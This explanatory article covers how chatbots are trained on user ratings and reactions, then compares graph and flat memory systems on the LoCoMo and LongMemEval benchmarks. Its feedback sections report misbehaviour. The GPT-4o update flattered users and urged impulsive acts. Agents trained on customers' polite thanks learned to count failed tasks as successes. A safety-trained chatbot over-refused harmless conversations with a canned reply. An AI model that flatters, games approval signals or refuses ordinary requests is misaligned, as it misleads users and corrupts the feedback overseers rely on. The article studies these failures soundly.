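Xu and colleagues used the ratings to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts whether people would consider a reply good. It could then label the chatbot's many unrated replies. In further training, the chatbot learned to make the good replies more probable. For the bad ones, a second loss made each word less probable relative to another word the chatbot might have used. The researchers compared several kinds of training data on a version with 3 billion weights:

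| Added to the training data | Replies the reward model rated good |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% |
| The chatbot's replies, with users' ratings | 85.1% |
| The chatbot's replies, labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| The chatbot's replies, labelled by a reward model trained on ratings from users and paid judges, plus safety data | 90.4% |

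Imitating the users made the chatbot worse, and using their raw ratings helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from using a reward model to extend the ratings to other replies. The table overstates the last version's performance, because the reward model that graded it had also labelled its training data.

But people also preferred the retrained chatbot. After three rounds of training, paid judges rated 94.4% of the largest version's replies good, up from 85.3%. Users of the public site liked 3.47% of its replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

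Training on the ratings did not make the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of the small version's replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then trained it to answer unsafe messages with a canned reply, "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" This made 99.4% of its replies safe, but it also used the sentence in harmless conversations, and the share of replies rated good fell to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the sentence and added examples of harmless conversations in which it was the wrong reply. That brought the share rated good back to 90.4%, with 99.6% of replies safe.

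More detailed feedback can help further. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), paid participants gave several kinds of feedback to chatbots that search the web. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone raised one chatbot's share of good replies from 49.3% to 55.5%. Adding corrections to the failed step, such as a badly chosen search query, raised it to 59.1%.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

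Sincere users can distort a model too. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

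OpenAI didn't publish its weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 10% | Total with thumbs at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Neither signal has changed, but training favours the flattering reply once the thumbs ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may like praise today and regret acting on it a month later.

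OpenAI's checks before release missed the flattery, which it had no specific test for. A small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged that trial partly by thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably caused the flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

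Ju and colleagues' filters wouldn't have helped, because they look for people who disagree with the majority, and many users liked the flattering replies. It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the flattery, because OpenAI also mentions changes to memory and fresher data, and it published no measurements that separate the effects.

### Reading people's reactions in 2026

Most users never rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, so developers also look for signals in users' behavior. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a public chatbot trained models to predict whether a user would react to a reply with an emoji or ask for another version. How to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question, according to the paper.

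One difficulty is that people act on some good replies and not on others. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) takes copying as its example. A user copies a reply only if they like it and also have a reason to copy it:

P(copies) = P(likes) × P(copies, given that they like it)

Suppose 80% of users like an answer about a historical date but only 5% of those copy it, while 50% like a draft e-mail and 60% of those copy it. The copy rates are 4% and 30%, so a model that treated copying as approval would learn to rate the e-mail far higher, even though fewer users liked it.

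Users may also dislike correct replies. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' reactions in real conversations and includes a separate check for justified safety refusals. Without this check, a reward model could learn from users' annoyance that refusing a dangerous request is a mistake.

Politeness causes the opposite error. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small versions of Qwen3 work through 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted. In one set of experiments, the model bought things in a simulated online shop, with simulated customers. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 to 62 out of 100 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

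Kongsilp then used a separate network to rate the model's attempts from the customers' reactions. When one customer wanted loafers, the model bought nothing. The customer thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the network counted this as full approval. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

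An improved network first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. Four of five runs then stayed close to the best possible judge for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The network accepted only about two attempts a day, though Kongsilp did not establish that this caused the decline.

### What users are in a position to judge

Users' reactions can't teach an agent what the users don't know, even if the agent reads them perfectly. Kongsilp's second set of experiments used a customer service test in which the customer can't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it, although it had not completed the task. Of the conversations that the network accepted as successes, 80% were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's share of completed tasks fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to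 13% when the judge knew the true outcomes, so the customers' thanks don't explain the whole loss. Catastrophic forgetting may be part of the cause.

Users are better placed to judge what they can see, such as whether a reply was on topic or had the tone they wanted. They can also supply recent facts that the model may not have. For example, someone who has just found the library closed on a Monday could correct a chatbot that asks what it should have said. None of these studies measured whether users' corrections made a model's facts more accurate, and a single correction may be mistaken or malicious. This is another reason to store such facts in a graph rather than in the model's weights.

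Users often rate an answer before they can check it. Someone given the wrong opening time for a library may thank the agent and discover the mistake only on arrival. Kongsilp proposes learning from later actions, such as a returned purchase, a cancelled booking or a repeated request. These would reveal some failures that the user had politely overlooked or not yet noticed, but Kongsilp has not tested the idea.

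## Storing a conversation as a graph: the tests on LoCoMo

When a user mentions a new job, an agent with a conversation memory can save the fact outside the model, without any retraining. A typical system has four steps:

1. After each exchange, a language model picks out facts worth keeping.
2. The program stores them.
3. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, the program replaces the old one or marks it as out of date.
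4. When the user asks something later, the program looks up the relevant facts and adds them to the model's input.

Unlike the facts that O'Neill and colleagues trained into a model, a stored fact stays the same until the program changes it. But the agent depends on a model to pick out the facts and on a search to find them.

A program can store a conversation as a list of separate notes, which it searches by embedding, or as a knowledge graph. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a graph lets one search join several linked facts. Suppose a user mentions a sister called Ana in one chat and says in another that Ana lives in Lisbon. When the user plans a visit to "my sister", the program can follow one link from the user to Ana and another from Ana to Lisbon.

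### One new job in three memories

Suppose Maya tells an agent on 10 January that she started work at a bakery that day. On 15 June she says she started a new job at a museum two weeks ago.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory system with a flat version and a graph version. In the flat version, a model reads the new exchange along with the last ten messages and a summary of the conversation, and writes a note such as "Maya works at a museum". The program finds the ten stored notes whose embeddings are closest to the new note's. The model then adds the new note, updates or deletes an old one, or does nothing.

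The museum note contradicts the bakery note, so the model selects the delete operation. The algorithm printed in the paper then removes the bakery note but has no step that adds the museum note. The working system presumably does add it, since otherwise it would have no record of Maya's job.

The graph version writes the new fact as a triple, (Maya, works at, museum), and attaches it to the existing node for Maya if the embeddings are close enough. A model looks for links that conflict with the new triple and marks (Maya, works at, bakery) as invalid without deleting it. To answer a question, the program follows the links from any node the question names and compares the embedding of the whole question with that of every triple.

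Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, present a graph that records four dates for each fact. Two show when the fact was true, and two show when the system recorded it and when it withdrew it. The program knows when Maya sent her message, so it can convert "two weeks ago" to 1 June:

| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya works at the bakery | 10 January | 1 June | 10 January | 15 June |
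| Maya works at the museum | 1 June | – | 15 June | – |

The last two columns would help a developer see why the agent was still asking about the bakery on 10 June. Zep also keeps the original messages and links each fact to the message it came from.

Zep searches by embedding, by matching words and by following links, and gives the model each fact with the dates when it was true. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that this search ignores time. If Maya asks what she was doing in March, the model can use the dates on the facts it receives, but Zep doesn't use dates to find facts from March.

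The program can tell Maya where she works now from any of the three memories, but it needs one of the two graphs to tell her where she worked before. The graphs make this possible because they keep old facts, not because they have links. A flat list of dated notes could do the same if the program never deleted any.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Researchers mostly test these systems on two sets of questions. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *GRAVITY*, describe both. LoCoMo has ten long conversations between pairs of invented people, which a program wrote and people checked. Each has about 600 messages in up to 32 sessions. There are 1,986 questions:

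- 841 need a fact from one place in the conversation.
- 282 combine facts from several sessions.
- 321 are about dates and the order of events.
- 96 also need outside knowledge.
- 446 are "adversarial" questions that the conversation can't answer, so the right response is to say so. Many researchers leave these out.

LongMemEval has 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant. Some are about facts that change, such as the user's job, and 30 contain a false premise that the assistant should notice.

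The LoCoMo conversations are fairly short for tests of long-term memory. Sun, Cao and colleagues put the average at 16,000 tokens and Chhikara and colleagues at 26,000, and current models can read either in one go. Chhikara and colleagues included this option in their test. They left out the adversarial questions and had a language model judge each answer:

| Memory | Correct answers | Median time to answer |
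|---|---|---|
| Best plain text search | 61.0% | 0.8 seconds |
| Zep | 66.0% | 1.3 seconds |
| Mem0, flat | 66.9% | 0.7 seconds |
| Mem0, graph | 68.4% | 1.1 seconds |
| Whole conversation | 72.9% | 9.9 seconds |

Giving the model the whole conversation produced the best answers but took much longer. The judge's instructions were to be generous and accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the correct one. If the correct answer was a shell necklace, a judge that followed this literally could accept a shell bracelet.

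The graph version beat the flat one by 2.6 points on questions about time and by 2.8 on questions that need outside knowledge. But it did 4.0 points worse on questions that combine information from several sessions, where links between facts should help most, and 1.4 points worse on questions about a single fact.

The overall scores also don't match these category scores. Weighting each category by its number of questions puts the graph slightly behind the flat version, at 61.4% to 62.1%.

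Dates seem to matter more than links for questions about time. ChatGPT's own memory feature got only 21.7% of these right, mainly because most of its notes had no dates. Mem0 got 55.5% with flat, dated notes and 58.1% with the graph.

Rasmussen and colleagues report that Zep scored 94.8% on an older memory test, against 93.4% for an earlier system, MemGPT, and improved accuracy on LongMemEval by up to 18.5%. Like the Mem0 results, these come from comparing whole systems that differ in many ways, so they can't show what the graph contributed.

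### Changing only the search

*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (Sun, 2026) compared flat search with graph search, keeping everything else the same. Both used the original LoCoMo messages and the same embeddings, and both passed 25 messages to the same model to write the answers.

The flat search ranks messages by how close their embeddings are to the question's. For the graph, GPT-3.5 picks out the people, places and things in each message. Each person, place or thing becomes a node linked to every message that mentions it. Each message is also linked to its speaker and to the messages just before and after it.

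To answer a question, the program picks out the names in the question and finds the matching nodes. Each message linked to a matching node gets a score, which is lower if the node has many links, since a name that comes up everywhere says little about where to look. The messages on either side get half of that score. The program then ranks the messages that have a score by

total = 0.3 × name score + 0.7 × similarity to the question

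If there are fewer than 25 such messages, ordinary search supplies the rest.

Suppose someone asks when Evan's painting class starts, and the answer is in the message "Tuesday evening, I can't wait!" In this invented example, that message has a similarity of only 0.3 to the question. The message before it mentions the painting class and has a name score of 0.8, so the message with the answer gets a name score of 0.4. Its total is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.33. A message about another class has a similarity of 0.4 and a name score of 0.1, for a total of 0.31. Flat search would rank the message about the other class higher, but graph search puts the right message first.

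LoCoMo lists the messages that contain the evidence for each answer. Sun measured how much of this evidence each search found, then scored the answers by word overlap (F1). The table covers all 1,986 questions:

| Messages passed on | Evidence found, flat | Evidence found, graph | F1, flat | F1, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.4% | 64.2% | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 41.8 | 42.1 |
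| 25 | 79.7% | 84.5% | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| 50 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 42.1 | 41.8 |

With 25 messages, the graph found 4.7 points more of the evidence (95% interval 3.7 to 5.8). F1 rose by 0.5 points (95% interval −0.6 to 1.6), so the gain in answer quality could be zero. The graph found more evidence at every setting but never clearly improved the answers.

Sun then removed parts of the graph search one at a time and found that the graph was a useful addition to embeddings but couldn't replace them. Without the name scores, the search found no more evidence than flat search. Removing the links between neighbouring messages caused a drop of 1.7 points, and removing the links to speakers caused a drop of 1.5. Removing the similarity to the question caused by far the largest drop, 17.5 points, and was the only change that clearly lowered F1.

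### Why better evidence barely changed the answers

The first reason is that extra evidence, whatever its source, raised this model's F1 very little. With flat search, going from 5 to 25 messages raised the evidence found by 20 points and F1 by only about 2. Going from 25 to 50 messages added 7 points of evidence and nothing to F1. At the rate of the first increase, the graph's 4.7 extra points of evidence would add about half a point of F1. Sun measured a gain of that size, but it is too small for a test this size to detect.

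F1 is also a crude measure of whether an answer is right. One question asks how long Mel and her husband have been married. Without links between neighbouring messages, the graph search missed the evidence, and the model gave a wordy wrong answer that scored 0.429. With the links, the model correctly answered "5 years" but scored 0.364, because its answer shared fewer words with the reference.

Sometimes the model had the evidence but didn't use it well. For a question about Dr. Seuss, both searches found the message saying that Caroline collects classic children's books, but neither answer gave the reason in the reference answer. Finding a related message also doesn't help with the adversarial questions, more than a fifth of the total, because the right response is to decline to answer. F1 on these was only about 10 out of 100.

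Irrelevant messages can also make a model less accurate. Sun, Cao and colleagues found that a model answered 84.9% of questions correctly when given only the evidence, and 75.6% when the same evidence was scattered among other messages. This effect is larger than the one Canedo found with Wikidata triples, perhaps because chat messages are harder to tell apart than short, uniform facts.

Sun used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, to generate answers of at most 32 tokens each. A stronger model might make more use of the extra evidence, or it might do equally well with the flat search. The ten conversations are also a small sample.

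### Much larger gains from system builders

Other papers report much bigger improvements. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which stores events, personal details and relationships as different kinds of node. Before MOSAIC saves a new fact, a model checks it against similar facts already in the graph. If they conflict, the program can update the old fact, reject the new one or flag both for a person to review.

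MOSAIC answered 89.4% of the LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for flat Mem0 and 61.4% for Mem0's graph version. Zhao and colleagues credit the structure of their graph. But they ran MOSAIC on a Qwen model from February 2026 and copied the Mem0 results from Chhikara and colleagues' paper, which used GPT-4o mini. The 27-point gap therefore combines the effects of a newer model and a different memory, which we can't separate from these scores. The same figures count slightly against graphs, since flat Mem0 did better than the graph version.

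Scores for the same product also vary widely between papers. This table shows what three research teams found when they ran Mem0 on LoCoMo, next to the best score for their own system:

| Tested by | Model that wrote the answers | Mem0 | Their own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 66.9% | 68.4% (Mem0 with graph) |
| Sun, Cao and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 51.0% | 75.8% |
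| Sun, Cao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 83.9% |
| Pham and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 20.1% | 60.2% |

The last row comes from *MemORAI* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They used every question in the benchmark, a smaller open model and a different judge, all of which could lower the scores. Their model got 33.4% right when it had the whole conversation, compared with 72.9% in the Mem0 paper.

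Each team's own system came first among the memory systems it tested. Teams know how to set up their own product and may leave competitors on default settings. The order of two competitors can also change with the test. With GPT-4o mini, Sun, Cao and colleagues found that Zep beat Mem0 on LoCoMo, 54.7% to 51.0%, but lost to it on LongMemEval, 48.2% to 52.6%.

### A builder whose system lost

Acuña (2026), in *EngramaBench*, tested his own graph memory, Engrama, and reported that it did worse than giving the model everything. He used a language model to write 100 conversations for five invented people, including a startup founder and a musician. Each person's life has five areas, or "spaces", such as work and family. There are 150 questions, and GPT-4o answered them all, using either the full history, Engrama or a flat version of Mem0:

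| Score from 0 to 1 | Full history | Engrama | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area of life | 0.734 | 0.600 | 0.285 |
| Several areas | 0.629 | 0.653 | 0.527 |
| Change over time | 0.390 | 0.323 | 0.236 |
| Declining questions with false premises | 0.975 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Combining evidence into a conclusion | 0.331 | 0.296 | 0.226 |
| Overall | 0.619 | 0.537 | 0.481 |

Engrama scored highest only on questions that connect several areas of a person's life, where links should help. But its lead was 0.024 on 30 questions, less than one question's share of the score. When Acuña turned off either of two components that helped with these questions, the overall score rose slightly.

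The graph also did worst at declining questions with false premises. Acuña suggests that when a question asks about something that never happened, following links can turn up plausible but irrelevant facts. GraphRAG's global search had a similar weakness when the documents contained no answer. Mem0 may have scored perfectly on the false-premise questions partly because it found little on any subject.

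Engrama and Mem0 differ in more than the use of a graph. Engrama is proprietary, and Acuña doesn't publish how it weights or searches the graph, so others can't check what produced its lead over Mem0.

### When the facts never reach the graph

Cherif (2026), in *AgentMemBench*, tested five simple kinds of memory that he had built himself, along with his own versions of two published systems. On 200 LoCoMo questions, he measured how often the top five results included the right part of the conversation:

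| Memory | Evidence found |
|---|---|
| Flat store of embeddings | 57.3% |
| Graph modelled on HippoRAG, a published system | 37.0% |
| Summaries of older messages | 0.5% |
| Simple graph of names | 0.1% |
| Most recent messages only | 0.0% |

Cherif advises against the simple graph, but his result reflects how he built it more than the merits of graphs in general. He used an off-the-shelf program, spaCy, to pick out names, and found that it missed many of them in informal chat and couldn't work out whom a word like "she" referred to. When a name is missing, no link leads to the message. Sun used a language model for this step and kept embeddings as well. Sun's graph found 64.2% of the evidence in its top five results, though the two papers measure this slightly differently.

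Commercial systems that use language models also miss facts. Zhao and colleagues reprint results from HaluMem, a benchmark that checks what a memory system extracts and whether it updates facts correctly. On the shorter of its two sets of conversations, flat Mem0 captured 42.9% of the facts it should have and made 25.5% of the updates correctly. Mem0's graph version did about the same, at 43.3% and 24.5%. On the longer set, both captured less than 4% of the facts. If the system misses Maya's new job, it never marks her bakery job as out of date, so the dates in the graph don't help.

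MOSAIC captured 83.9% of the facts on the shorter set but made only 55.8% of the updates correctly, compared with 62.1% for a system called MemOS. Several of the people who built MemOS also wrote HaluMem, so this benchmark isn't fully independent either.

Some facts are stored in the wrong form. Sun, Cao and colleagues built an add-on that keeps profiles of people, events and topics next to an existing memory. It improved the average score of all the systems they tried, but it also caused new mistakes, and they sorted 50 of these by hand. In 38%, it had replaced a specific fact with a broad description. In 32%, it had got a date wrong, for example by turning a vague phrase into a definite but false date. In 20%, it had attached a detail to the wrong person or thing. In the remaining 10%, it had replaced a distinctive event with a general theme.

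When the researchers gave the model only these records, without the original system's memories, accuracy fell by about five points. This is a good reason to keep the original messages, as both Zep and Sun's graph do.

### Cost, delay and deletion

As with GraphRAG, a language model has to read everything in advance to build the graph. For Sun's ten conversations, this took 5,873 model calls and 3.7 million input tokens. At public prices, the whole experiment, including the answers, would cost under $5. The first search for each question took 1.5 seconds on average, mostly because a model first had to pick out the names in the question.

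Sun, Cao and colleagues' add-on used 193,000 tokens to process one conversation of about 16,000 tokens. Reading the whole conversation for every question would use as many tokens after about 12 questions, and beyond that point using the stored records takes fewer. The number of tokens saved grows with the length of the history, which for a real user could be far longer than anything in LoCoMo.

Acuña's costs show the same trade-off. Answering his 150 questions cost $3.33 with the full history, $0.67 with Engrama and $0.36 with Mem0, not counting the cost of building the memories.

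Chhikara and colleagues criticised Zep for the size of its graph and the delay before it could be searched reliably. By their count, the graph used more than 600,000 tokens per conversation, over 20 times as much as the conversation itself, because it stored summaries on the nodes as well as facts on the links. Mem0's flat notes used 7,000 tokens and its graph 14,000. Searches straight after adding a conversation to Zep often failed, but the same searches worked much better several hours later. Mem0's graph was ready within a minute.

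These figures come from a competitor, and Zep may have changed since 2025. However, *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) also found that several memory products keep processing a message after accepting it. This delay matters if Maya opens a new chat a few minutes later and the agent asks about the bakery, but not while she stays in the same chat, because the model can still see her message.

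Neither LoCoMo nor LongMemEval tests whether a user can get a fact removed. If Maya asks an agent with a flat store to forget the bakery, the program has to find and delete every note that mentions it. In Zep, the history that lets the agent answer questions about her past leaves more to delete, including the out-of-date fact about the bakery, the original message and possibly summaries.
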